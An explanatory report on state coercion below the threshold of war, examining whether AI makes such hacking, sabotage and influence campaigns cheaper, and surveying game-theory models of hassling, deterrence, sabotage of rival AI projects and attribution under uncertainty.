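# AI and coercion between states below the threshold of war

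## Coercion below the threshold of war and the claim about AI

Sub-threshold coercion is one state's use of hostile acts to pressure another while keeping those acts below the level that would bring a military response. Governments and researchers also call it gray-zone or hybrid activity. The acts include hacking, sabotage, covert propaganda and the use of armed groups whose sponsor disowns them. In its *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), a set of definitions for US intelligence agencies, the National Intelligence Council found the idea in Chinese and Greek theorists of the fifth century BCE. Western researchers made the name "gray zone" popular only in the 2010s.

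Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the standard example of coercion below the threshold of war. In late February, armed men in uniforms without insignia took over the regional parliament and the airports of Crimea, a peninsula in southern Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin said they were local self-defense forces. Russia annexed the peninsula on March 18, and in April Putin acknowledged that Russian soldiers had been there. Few foreign governments had believed his denial, but it gave governments that did not want to act a reason to wait, and by the time he dropped it Russia controlled Crimea. Analysts call this ability to dispute one's role, even unconvincingly, deniability.

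Ukraine was not a member of NATO, so the alliance had no treaty duty to defend it. The soldiers, who became known as "little green men", still worried NATO governments because the same method might work against a member. NATO (2021) described the difficulty as one of ambiguity, because an alliance that decides by consensus decides slowly when its members cannot agree on what is happening. NATO adopted a strategy against hybrid warfare in 2015.

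The National Intelligence Council looks for several signs of a gray-zone campaign. A state, or someone acting for it, knowingly breaks international norms or exploits gaps in them. It pursues a political or security goal, seeks a material effect or a substantial change in the status quo, and intends to stay below the level of sustained combat. Much of this concerns intent, so an investigator cannot tell from a severed cable alone whether it was cut as part of a campaign. The council reserves "hybrid warfare" for gray-zone acts that a state combines with conventional military operations, while NATO uses "hybrid" for gray-zone acts with or without such operations. The council says Chinese and Russian leaders regard much of what Washington calls gray-zone activity as routine statecraft and believe the United States practices it against them.

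### Coercion, espionage and damage

Not every hostile act below the threshold of war is coercion in the strict sense. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". The first is brute force, which overcomes the other side's strength, while the second is coercion, which works on its choices. Coercion requires that the victim expects harm, knows what the attacker wants, and believes that giving way will stop or prevent the harm. Complying must also be less bad for the victim than the threatened harm. By this test, Russia's seizure of Crimea was mostly brute force, because Russia took the peninsula itself rather than hurting Ukraine until Ukraine handed it over.

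In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gave an example of coercion without violence. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies, and they withdrew. Schelling used the term compellence for threats meant to make a rival do something, as distinct from deterrence, which is meant to keep a rival from starting something. Compellence is usually harder because it needs a deadline and a demand clear enough to obey.

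Deniable attacks are poorly suited to coercion because a government that does not know who is hurting it, or why, does not know what to concede. An attacker may therefore want its victim to guess the truth while outsiders remain in doubt, which is difficult to achieve.

Espionage is the secret collection of information, and in cyberspace, according to the National Intelligence Council, it leaves the victim's data intact and available. Hackers who break into a foreign ministry and copy its email have spied. If they wipe its servers, they have done damage, and if they also let the ministry understand that more will follow unless it lifts a set of sanctions, they have tried to coerce it. The break-in may look the same in all three cases, and hackers who entered to spy can often use the same access later to destroy data. Most of the public evidence about AI and hacking concerns the break-in,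 and evidence that AI helped someone steal documents does not show that AI helped a state change another state's policy.

States have three main instruments for this kind of pressure. The broadest is the cyber operation, any action on computers and networks to spy or attack. Sabotage is deliberate physical damage to infrastructure, factories or military supplies. An influence campaign tries to change what people in another country believe or how they behave politically, usually while hiding who is behind it. States often combine these instruments. Before the 2016 US election, hackers linked to the Russian government broke into the networks of American political parties to support an influence campaign. A state may carry out any of the three through a proxy, a person or group that acts for it without belonging to it.

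### Where the threshold lies

The legal threshold rests on two phrases in the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) obliges members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice gave weight to this difference in wording in 1986, when it ruled on American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua. As *Nicaragua Before the International Court of Justice* recounts, the court distinguished the gravest uses of force, which amount to armed attacks, from less grave ones. On this view, a state can use force illegally against another without giving the victim a right to respond with force in self-defense, provided the force falls short of an armed attack.

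The court's test was the "scale and effects" of the act. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, an entry in an online law guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Tallinn, applies the test to hacking. Only cyber operations that seriously injure or kill a number of people, or that significantly damage or destroy property, would undoubtedly be armed attacks. It is therefore unclear whether a hack that scrambles a country's bank records for a week but hurts nobody would qualify. The United States holds that any illegal use of force permits force in self-defense, so it could disagree with an ally about whether an act crosses the threshold.

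For NATO members the political threshold is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which need not be military. Prucková, in *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, notes that the allies have invoked the article only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that every member must agree to invoke it. In 2014 the allies declared that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and in 2016 they extended this to hybrid attacks. In 2021 they added that a series of malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack even if no single one did (Defense One, 2021). They repeated the position on hybrid operations at their 2024 summit (DefenseScoop, 2024), when arson and sabotage that they blamed on Russia had made the matter pressing.

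The allies have never said how much damage would be enough. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, told a Paris conference in 2018 that the level "must remain purposefully vague". Prucková explains that a published threshold would show adversaries how much they could safely do, while uncertainty may lead them to hold back. Some vagueness is also unavoidable. Schelling observed that no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, and that nobody can list in advance every trespass that would matter.

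The opposing case is that an adversary may read a vague line as a weak one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's Deterrence Problem* argued that the alliance, by leaving its rules for retaliation undefined, "invites adversaries to test the waters". Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how the adversary has seen earlier tests end. In practice, the decision is political every time. Diaz, in *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, a 2026 guide for American officials, lists the factors in it, including the scale of the attacks, the importance of the target, their cumulative effect, and how confident the victim is about who did it.

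### Attribution, escalation and crisis stability

Attribution means deciding who is responsible for an act, and people often confuse its three senses. Technical attribution rests on evidence such as reused code, server records or a ship's track, and usually yields a probability. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold another state responsible, in public or in private. Legal attribution is a judgment about whether the state is responsible for the act under international law. If a proxy carried out the act, this generally requires showing that the state instructed, directed or controlled the proxy. Investigators can be nearly sure which group wrote a piece of malware while their own government stays silent to protect an intelligence source. A government can also name a culprit on evidence that would not satisfy a court. Diaz advises governments to decide in advance how much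 confidence each kind of response requires, and not to wait for legal proof.

A state must recognize that it is the target of a campaign before it can work out who is behind it, a problem Diaz calls campaign recognition. A warehouse fire, a dragged anchor and a drone over an airport each look like crime or accident, and the pattern tends to appear only in retrospect. The attacker gains time both while the campaign goes unrecognized and while the victim tries to attribute it.

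Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It may be deliberate, as when a state moves from stealing data to destroying it, or unintended, as when malware spreads from a military network into hospitals. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or escalating. Two states whose missiles could each survive a surprise attack can wait for better information. If one of them fears it will lose its missiles unless it fires them now, waiting becomes dangerous and the crisis is unstable, even if neither government wants a war.

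### Why small attacks can look safe

The best-known explanation for why conflict moves to lower levels is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in a 1965 essay on the balance of terror. If two rivals can each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, even after absorbing a first strike, neither will start a major war. But each also knows that the other will not start one over something small, so small attacks become safer, and stability at the level of major war produces instability at lower levels.

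Krepon applied the idea to India and Pakistan in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani forces occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the two armies fought there for more than two months without widening the war. An Indian government committee later considered whether the nuclear tests had ruled out a major conventional war. It concluded that they possibly had not, or had done so only up to a certain threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited the margin below that threshold.

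*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) accepts that the paradox encouraged violence between the superpowers during the Cold War but denies that it explains the conflict in South Asia. It also argues that the paradox operates through leaders' beliefs about the chance that a small conflict will grow, which is not an objective fact they can look up. This matters well beyond Kashmir, because two leaders with different beliefs about that chance can enter a war that each thought impossible. Krepon, who was pessimistic about the region, thought events there had amply confirmed that nuclear weapons raise tensions at lower levels but had not yet confirmed that they prevent a large war.

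Snyder's argument concerns why a state might dare to act, and Schelling's account of salami tactics describes how it proceeds. The phrase goes back at least to the late 1940s, when, according to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of cutting off his rivals like slices of salami. Schelling's own illustration was a child whose parents have said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little. No single step seems worth a quarrel, and before long the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

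A state does the same when it probes a commitment in a way it can disown. If it meets resistance, it calls the trespass an accident; otherwise, it has a precedent and can go further. The method works best where there is no natural stopping point between small and large violations. It can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time without realizing that American patience had a limit. He suggested that a defender who cannot enforce every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. NATO's 2021 language about cumulative cyber activity seems to be another answer to the tactic, since it lets the allies count small violations together.

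### The claim about AI

An early version of the claim about AI appeared in Just Security's *AI, Law of Armed Conflict, and "Liminal" Conflict*, written soon after China announced its national plan for AI development. The article argued that many of the most consequential military uses of AI would be in gathering and analyzing intelligence, and that these uses favor proxy wars, hybrid operations and other conflict short of open war. It also argued that China and Russia think AI gives them an advantage over the United States, and that this belief, true or not, invites overconfidence and dangerous bets. If so, AI could make the world less stable even where the tools work badly. In *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, Plummer (2025), a former US defense official, made the general claim more bluntly, calling AI an accelerant for influence operations, economic coercion and cyber campaigns. Both articles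 rely on strategic reasoning and offer no measurements.

The claim is easier to test as a chain of four links:

1. AI lowers the cost of hostile acts below the threshold.
2. Lower cost leads states to commit more of them.
3. Attribution gets worse.
4. Crises between states become less stable, or more stable.

Cost here means money, skilled labor, time and the risk of getting caught. The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. A group that uses a chatbot to polish an email it could have written anyway gains very little. The larger savings would presumably come from AI agents, which use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, because they could replace scarce specialists.

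Making coercive acts easier does not necessarily make them more common. If a state runs few operations because it has few good hackers, AI may well increase the number. If it holds back because it fears retaliation, or because it has no demand that its rival would plausibly meet, making operations easier changes little. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about governments' decisions, which tests of the software's capabilities will not provide.

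It is uncertain whether AI makes attacks harder or easier to attribute. An attacker can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer being able to monitor its use, to imitate another group's language or code. But an attacker who uses a company's hosted model leaves records with that company, and investigators can use AI too. Attribution could also become harder without any rise in the number of attacks, because more groups use the same tools.

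Coercion below the threshold of war could make crises more stable or less stable. The hopeful view is that it gives rivals who would otherwise fight a way to vent pressure. Krepon describes how nuclear deterrence channeled the superpowers' contest into "safer" pursuits, in which each could penalize the other without a direct clash. Cheap hacking and covert influence would give governments more such options, and a government that can disable a server in response to an insult has less need to launch a missile.

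On the hopeful reading, a low-level act is a substitute for war, but on the fearful reading it is a possible first step toward war, because every additional act is another chance for a mistake. Malware may do more harm than its makers intended. A victim may mistake espionage for the start of an attack, blame the wrong state, or decide after many small injuries that it will tolerate no more.

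## Formal models of why states choose low-level conflict

A government that chooses a small hostile act has rejected at least two alternatives, doing nothing and going to war. Cheap AI tools make the world safer if governments use them instead of going to war, but more dangerous if those governments would otherwise have stayed at peace. Political scientists study this choice with game theory models, in which each state has a short list of moves, puts a value on every outcome, and picks its best move given what it expects the other side to do.

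### Hassling as a substitute for preventive war

Older models of crisis bargaining usually ended in either a peaceful settlement or a decisive war. In *Hassling* (2021), the political scientist Peter Schram examined a third outcome, which he called hassling, in which a state uses low-level operations to slow a rival's growth in power without a war. Schram showed that these operations, which academics and officials had tended to see as destabilizing, can also prevent a larger conflict.

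A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. A rising state will be able to demand more once it has grown, and it cannot credibly promise to hold back then. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, even though some division of the stakes would leave both states better off than war. The rival can ease this problem by hassling the rising state, which shrinks the coming shift in power. If the shift becomes small enough, the rival will prefer the bargain it will face later to war now.

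*When Deterrence Fails* (2020), a working paper by Schram, builds on the same idea and sets out the order of moves. In the model, two states dispute a prize of fixed value, which can represent territory, influence or policy.

1. The rising state decides how much to invest in its future power, for example by building a nuclear reactor.
2. The rival sees the investment and responds. It can go to war before the investment pays off, hassle at a level it chooses, or accept.
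3. If the rival has not gone to war, it offers the rising state a share of the prize.
4. The rising state takes the offer or fights. Its chance of winning has gone up by the size of its investment, minus whatever the hassling took away.

The rival's best offer is always one just good enough to avoid a late war, so its real decision comes at step 2. The cost of hassling rises with the square of its intensity. Hassling can at most cancel the new investment, leaving the rising state at its original strength.

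The model's standard case is Operation Outside the Box in 2007, when Israel disabled Syria's air defenses electronically and bombed a reactor that Syria was building. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, note that Israeli leaders saw a nuclear-armed Syria as an existential threat, which in a two-outcome model would point to war. The raid destroyed the reactor but left the Syrian government in place and free to try again. The US invasion of Iraq in 2003, by contrast, overthrew the government whose weapons Washington feared. In Schelling's terms, the raid was brute force rather than coercion, because Israel destroyed the reactor without demanding anything from Syria.

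In an invented example, war is worth 45 points to the rival, and hassling is worth 55 points minus the cost of carrying it out. A new tool that cuts this cost from 15 points to 5 raises the value of hassling from 40 to 50, so the rival now prefers hassling to war.

| Value of accepting the rise | Value of war | Hassling before the new tool | Hassling after it | Change in the rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
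| 30 | 45 | 40 | 50 | From war to hassling |
| 48 | 45 | 40 | 50 | From peace to hassling |

Easier hacking prevents a war in the first row, but in the second it leads to harassment where there would have been peace. The rows differ only in how badly the rival would fare if it let the other state rise. If accepting that rise were worth 52, the new tool would change nothing. Controlled tests can measure whether AI has made hacking easier, but an analyst who knows only that cannot predict whether the result will be fewer wars or more harassment. Most hostile pairs of states are not on the brink of a preventive war in any given year, so the second row is probably the more common situation. The first row matters more when it does occur, because harassment then replaces a war.

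The example assumes that hassling never escalates to war by accident. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, drop that assumption. Suppose, in the second row, that an accidental war is worth minus 1,000 points. The rival gains only 2 points by hassling instead of accepting, so hassling is the better choice only if the chance of such a war is below about one in 530. A government that underestimates the risk may hassle even when the chance is higher than that.

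One of their numerical games illustrates how cheaper tools could affect the risk of war. A defender chooses between a mild operation with a 5 percent chance of war and a strong one with a 20 percent chance. The defender that is worse at fighting chooses the strong operation, because the mild one costs it almost as much and achieves less. If a new tool made only the mild operation cheap, this defender would switch to it and the risk of war would fall, but if the tool made both operations equally cheap, the defender would still choose the strong one. The effect of AI therefore depends on which kinds of operation it makes cheaper, and general-purpose hacking tools may well reduce the cost of both.

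Models of hassling depend on smaller power shifts making preventive war less likely, and there is some experimental support for this. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which a declining power could accept an offer or fight before the odds moved against it. The players fought fewer preventive wars when the power shift was smaller. They could not hassle, so the experiment does not show that people would hassle to shrink the shift.

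Hassling might also prevent war without weakening anyone. *Hassling as Money Burning* considers minor hostilities that would continue even after a major war. These hostilities would reduce what the victor gains, so the declining state has less reason to attack. On this account, two rivals may tolerate a harmful, inconclusive conflict because ending it would make war more tempting.

### Why better capability can backfire

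The example above held the size of the rise fixed. In Schram's game the rising state chooses it, considering how the rival is likely to respond. If the rising state knows exactly how good the rival is at hassling, it invests up to the point where the rival is indifferent between hassling and war. The rival therefore does no better than if it had fought, however good its tools for hassling are. If the rival's tools improve, the rising state can invest more without provoking a war, but the rival hassles harder and the rising state ends up with less than before.

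A rival does better when its ability to hassle is partly secret. Before the 2007 raid, Syria knew that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. It probably did not know that Israel could blind Syrian air defenses, or whether Israel would use up such a weapon on this target. A rival that is bad at hassling goes to war sooner because its option short of war is poor. The rising state does not know which kind of rival it faces, so it must either keep its investment low enough that neither kind would go to war, or invest more and risk war.

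Schram found, in work published as *When Capabilities Backfire* (2022), that in this situation a publicly visible improvement in hassling can leave the rival worse off. In the broad class of models he studied, this can happen in only two ways, which he calls predictability and emboldening. Putting invented numbers through his equations shows how each one works.

Suppose a rising state and its rival compete for a prize worth 100 points. The rising state would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting, so the rival can expect 60 points from war now. Hassling at the level that suits it best brings an unskilled rival a net gain of 2 points and a skilled one 8, and the rising state thinks the two types are equally likely. It chooses to add 22 percentage points to its future chance of winning, the most that an unskilled rival will tolerate without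 going to war. An unskilled rival ends with 60 points, while a skilled one gets 66 because the rising state limited its growth in case the rival was unskilled.

New tools that everyone can see now raise the gains from hassling to 8 and 10. The rising state can safely invest 28. The unskilled rival still ends with 60, while the skilled one falls to 62. Neither rival gains from being better at hassling, because the improvement has made them more alike and left less to bluff about (the predictability effect).

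Better tools for hassling can lead to war by emboldening the rising state. Suppose the rising state thinks there is a four-in-five chance that its rival is skilled, and hassling gains an unskilled rival 2 and a skilled one 6. The rising state plays safe by investing 22, and no war occurs. If better tools raise the gains to 3 and 10, the rising state does better by gambling on an investment of 30, which a skilled rival will answer with hassling and an unskilled one with war. The chance of war rises from zero to 20 percent. The skilled rival's payoff drops from 64 to 60, and the rising state also does worse than before the tools improved.

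Schram uses Iraq to illustrate emboldening. In 1998 the United States responded to Saddam Hussein's obstruction of weapons inspectors with Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. Saddam kept turning inspectors away and making false statements about his weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Schram suggests that Saddam had learned to expect limited strikes, and that he might have been more open if the United States had been less capable of them and war had seemed the more likely response. This account fits the model, but it depends on what Saddam believed, and other motives could explain his conduct. For instance, he had reason to fear that inspectors would reveal the location of his conventional arms to his enemies.

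Getting better at hassling a rival does not always backfire. If Israel could destroy every reactor with almost no effort or risk, its neighbors might stop paying for reactors. Schram doubts that many states can hassle this effectively, since a determined government will accept enormous losses or find ways to protect its program.

The distinction between public and secret ability seems important for AI. A state that relies on commercial or open-weight models has tools that its rivals can test, which should make it more predictable. A state with its own secret model is harder to predict. If AI mostly raises the hacking skills of weaker states toward a common, visible level, it reproduces the conditions for the predictability effect fairly closely. This is an inference from the formal model, and nobody has measured it.

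### Efficiency or deterrence

A state may stay below the threshold of war because small operations are the most efficient way to get what it wants, or because it fears the response to anything larger. In *The Shadow of Deterrence*, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) modeled both motives and looked for evidence that would distinguish them. Low-level aggression shows that deterrence has failed if the motive is efficiency, but it is a sign of partial success if the motive is fear, since the attacker would otherwise do more.

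Members of the team explained the test in an article for E-International Relations. If an attacker chooses limited means purely for efficiency, a stronger threat of war should not change how hard it hits. If it is holding back out of fear, its attacks should become milder where the defender is more likely to fight. They compared three Russian campaigns:

- Estonia had been a NATO member for three years when a dispute over a Soviet-era statue broke out in 2007. Russia's response was a wave of attacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic.
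- Georgia had only a loose promise of future membership in 2008. Russia sent in massed conventional forces and did not hide who they were.
- Ukraine had no NATO guarantee in 2014 but borders several members. Russia used disguised soldiers, separatist proxies and hacking, a level of force between the other two.

Crimea, with its naval base at Sevastopol, mattered a great deal to Moscow. If stakes alone had determined the level of force, Russia should have used more force against Ukraine than against Georgia, and at that time it did not. The researchers also analyzed 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018. Russia intervened less intensely against NATO members, and it shifted from special operations toward cyberattacks and election interference where the deterrent threat was stronger.

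This is the best evidence in the formal literature that fear of escalation shapes gray-zone conflict, but NATO did not choose its members at random. Georgia had breakaway regions with Russian troops already in them, which made an invasion easier there than in Estonia for reasons unrelated to the alliance. The data support little more than the claim in the study's abstract that NATO's threat "in part" restrained Russia.

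If the deterrence explanation is right, a government that avoids using tanks because it fears NATO will still avoid them when AI makes hacking cheaper, but it will probably hack more. Mild attacks on well-protected states would then become more common, but attackers would not dare to use more force.

Defeating low-level attacks can push the attacker to escalate. Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* on January 16, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine's border. The United States had given Ukraine $2.5 billion in military aid since 2014, the separatists were slowly losing, and Russian cyberattacks had barely affected the fighting. Russia could accept defeat, prolong a losing campaign or invade. The article did not predict which option Russia would choose, and the invasion began less than six weeks later.

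One war is not enough to confirm the argument, and Vladimir Putin had other reasons to attack. Still, the mechanism applies directly to cyber defense. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, a state whose hackers keep failing may give up or turn to arson and explosives. Gannon and colleagues recommend that defenders strengthen their capabilities at every level of conflict, so that an attacker blocked at one level does not find a weakness at the next.

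### Limited conflict as reassurance

Uncertainty about intentions can also cause preventive war, because a declining state may attack a rising one that never meant it harm. *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper by Schram and Yoder, models a rising state that privately knows how far its goals match its rival's. The rising state chooses how much to challenge the rival, which can respond with anything from inaction through hassling to war. They find that the option of a limited response rules out war and lets the rising state credibly reveal its intentions by holding back.

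The reasoning extends Yoder's work on limited containment in *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019). When war is the only possible response to a challenge, even a hostile state has a strong reason to behave well until it has grown stronger, so good behavior is weak evidence of friendly aims. If the likely response is more limited, a hostile state risks less by showing its ambitions and has less reason to fake restraint, which makes restraint better evidence of friendly aims.

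This resembles the emboldening effect but has a better outcome. In both cases, the hassling option encourages a hostile state to act sooner. *When Deterrence Fails* assumes uncertainty about the defender's ability, and the challenger's boldness leads to a bad gamble. *Putting Yourself Out There* instead assumes uncertainty about the challenger's aims, which its boldness reveals. Real rivals are usually unsure of both, so a government cannot rely on the reassuring effect alone.

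### What the models can establish

A formal model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is enough to refute a sweeping claim. Schram's work refutes the claims that low-level conflict always makes war more likely and that better tools always help the state that has them, but it does not show how often the exceptions occur. The payoffs represent the judgments of a few leaders, which researchers cannot observe, and the 45 and 55 in the example above are arbitrary.

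Results can also depend on details such as who makes the last offer, so Kenkel and Schram looked for patterns that hold under any bargaining procedure. In two-outcome models, a state with more hidden military strength is always at least as likely to end up at war as a weaker one. This no longer holds when hassling is available. In one of their illustrations, a weak defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from hassling, so it fights. A stronger defender gets 0.2 from war but 0.3 from hassling, so it does not fight. A state with a stock of secret software flaws might be in the stronger defender's position, since the flaws would help it in a war and even more in a precise attack on infrastructure. Whether the two abilities go together is an empirical question that varies from case to case.

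These models leave out much of what makes cyber conflict confusing. They treat each state as a single rational actor. In Schram's game, the rival also sees the investment it wants to stop, and the investing state knows who is hassling it. Analyzing uncertainty about who attacked requires a different kind of model.

### Deterrence by sabotage of AI projects

States may also use hassling to slow a rival's AI development, because a state that gets far ahead in AI may be the most alarming kind of rising power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would try to sabotage a rival's project before it achieved superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and that a state that lost control of it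 might endanger everyone.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed standoff in which states would sabotage any rival's all-out bid for dominance through AI. It is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. If every government expects this, all should be deterred from making such a bid. To keep the standoff stable, states would agree on a ladder of responses, discuss which projects they consider intolerable, allow some inspection, and refrain from fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic.

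#### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and argued that MAIM lacks most of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, which invites the salami tactics that Schelling described. Data centers might be hidden, and even if outsiders could see a project, they could not tell how dangerous its models were. Jason Ross Arnold made the same point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and they called the likely outcome a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

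Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that states can use an "intelligence recursion" as a red line, meaning the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, had objected that such a process might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections allow months or years. They added that deterrence can work with blurred lines, since no state has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

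Schram's model is of little use to either side here, because he assumed that the rival sees the investment. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor whose location Israeli intelligence already knew. It is less reasonable for an AI project, because rivals can see a data center from above but not what its models can do. A government that cannot tell recursive self-improvement from ordinary progress may attack too early or too late.

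#### Whether the threat is believable

Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might decide that disabling an American AI project was too dangerous, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is fragile, since it depends on huge data centers that are hard to bury because they give off so much heat, on laboratories with lax security, and on supply chains that a major power could block for months.

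The comparison with nuclear weapons has misled both critics and supporters. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) illustrates this with a simple formula. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π, failure brings destruction worth D, and the attacker loses I in either case. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 if the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 9,100 if the chance is one in ten. Forces that can survive a first strike make π small, so waiting is safe. Waiting is not safe in a race to AI that dominates everything, because the loser cannot retaliate.

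Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They describe MAIM as preemption, closer to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear program than to the standoff with Moscow. For the same reason, they hold that it does not depend on attribution, since an anonymous attack disables a data center as well as an attributed one. That is true of the damage, but they also want early, limited sabotage to communicate growing alarm, and a government can hardly understand that message if it does not know who sent it.

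#### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman and colleagues objected that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI program, because the state loses the program whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage. Schram's game has the same feature. Hassling can only cancel the new investment, and investing is free, so the rising state always invests something and accepts the hassling that follows. The model therefore gives more support to the prediction that states will sabotage one another's AI projects than to the prediction that the threat of sabotage will keep them from starting.

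The cost of AI data centers could change this. They take billions of dollars to build, and a government that expected to lose them every time might not start building, as in Schram's exception for very cheap and reliable hassling. Sabotage would have to work repeatedly, because code and expertise survive a ruined training run. Hendrycks and Khoja also make a more modest claim, that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. It could push the rival toward less dangerous research methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival pressed ahead anyway, that could reveal its intentions, which is close to what Schram and Yoder found.

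#### Whether the balance would last

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that MAIM requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. In the hassling model, the rival would lose the middle option of low-level conflict and have to choose between acceptance and something much nearer to war.

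Mazarr nevertheless recommends protection. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, harden and disperse them, and keep roughly level in capability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over trying to win or restrict the race. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country control over the others. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect a recursion to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage.

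This disagreement is about the value of accepting a rival's rise, which is also what differed between the two rows of the invented example. A state that can no longer sabotage its rival's project will live with it if acceptance is worth 48, but go to war if acceptance is worth 30. The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think the true value is closer to 48. In his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection edited by Jim Mitre, Michael Horowitz and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, isolated networks and other ways to deliver its weapons. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whatever its real capabilities. A government convinced that its nuclear deterrent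 was about to fail might attack even if Fearon were right.

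## Formal models of deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

In Schram's models, a state always knows who is hassling it. But a government that finds malware in its power grid may have only a list of suspects, and whichever one it punishes could be innocent. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled how this uncertainty affects deterrence. A threat deters less if the attacker has a fair chance of escaping blame. They also found that uncertainty links the suspects, because one state's aggression affects what all the others can get away with.

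### How the model works

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about who attacked, such as the location of the servers, the choice of target and the style of the code. Based on this signal, the defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

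The signal can mislead the defender in several ways, and Baliga and colleagues give real cases of each:

- A false alarm is evidence of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database. Hackers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party had staged it as a simulation.
- In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers.
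- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

To judge a suspect, the defender combines the evidence with what it knows about how often each suspect attacks. Let a₁ be the probability that suspect 1 attacked, and a₀ the probability that nobody did. Let e₁ be the probability of seeing this particular evidence if suspect 1 was responsible, and e₀ the probability of seeing it if there was no attack. By Bayes' rule, with n suspects:

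Probability that suspect 1 is guilty = a₁e₁ / (a₀e₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ)

Retaliating gives the defender a payoff of y, reduced by 1 if the target is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates when y is greater than the probability that the target is innocent. The probability of guilt must exceed 50% if y is 0.5, and 75% if y is 0.25.

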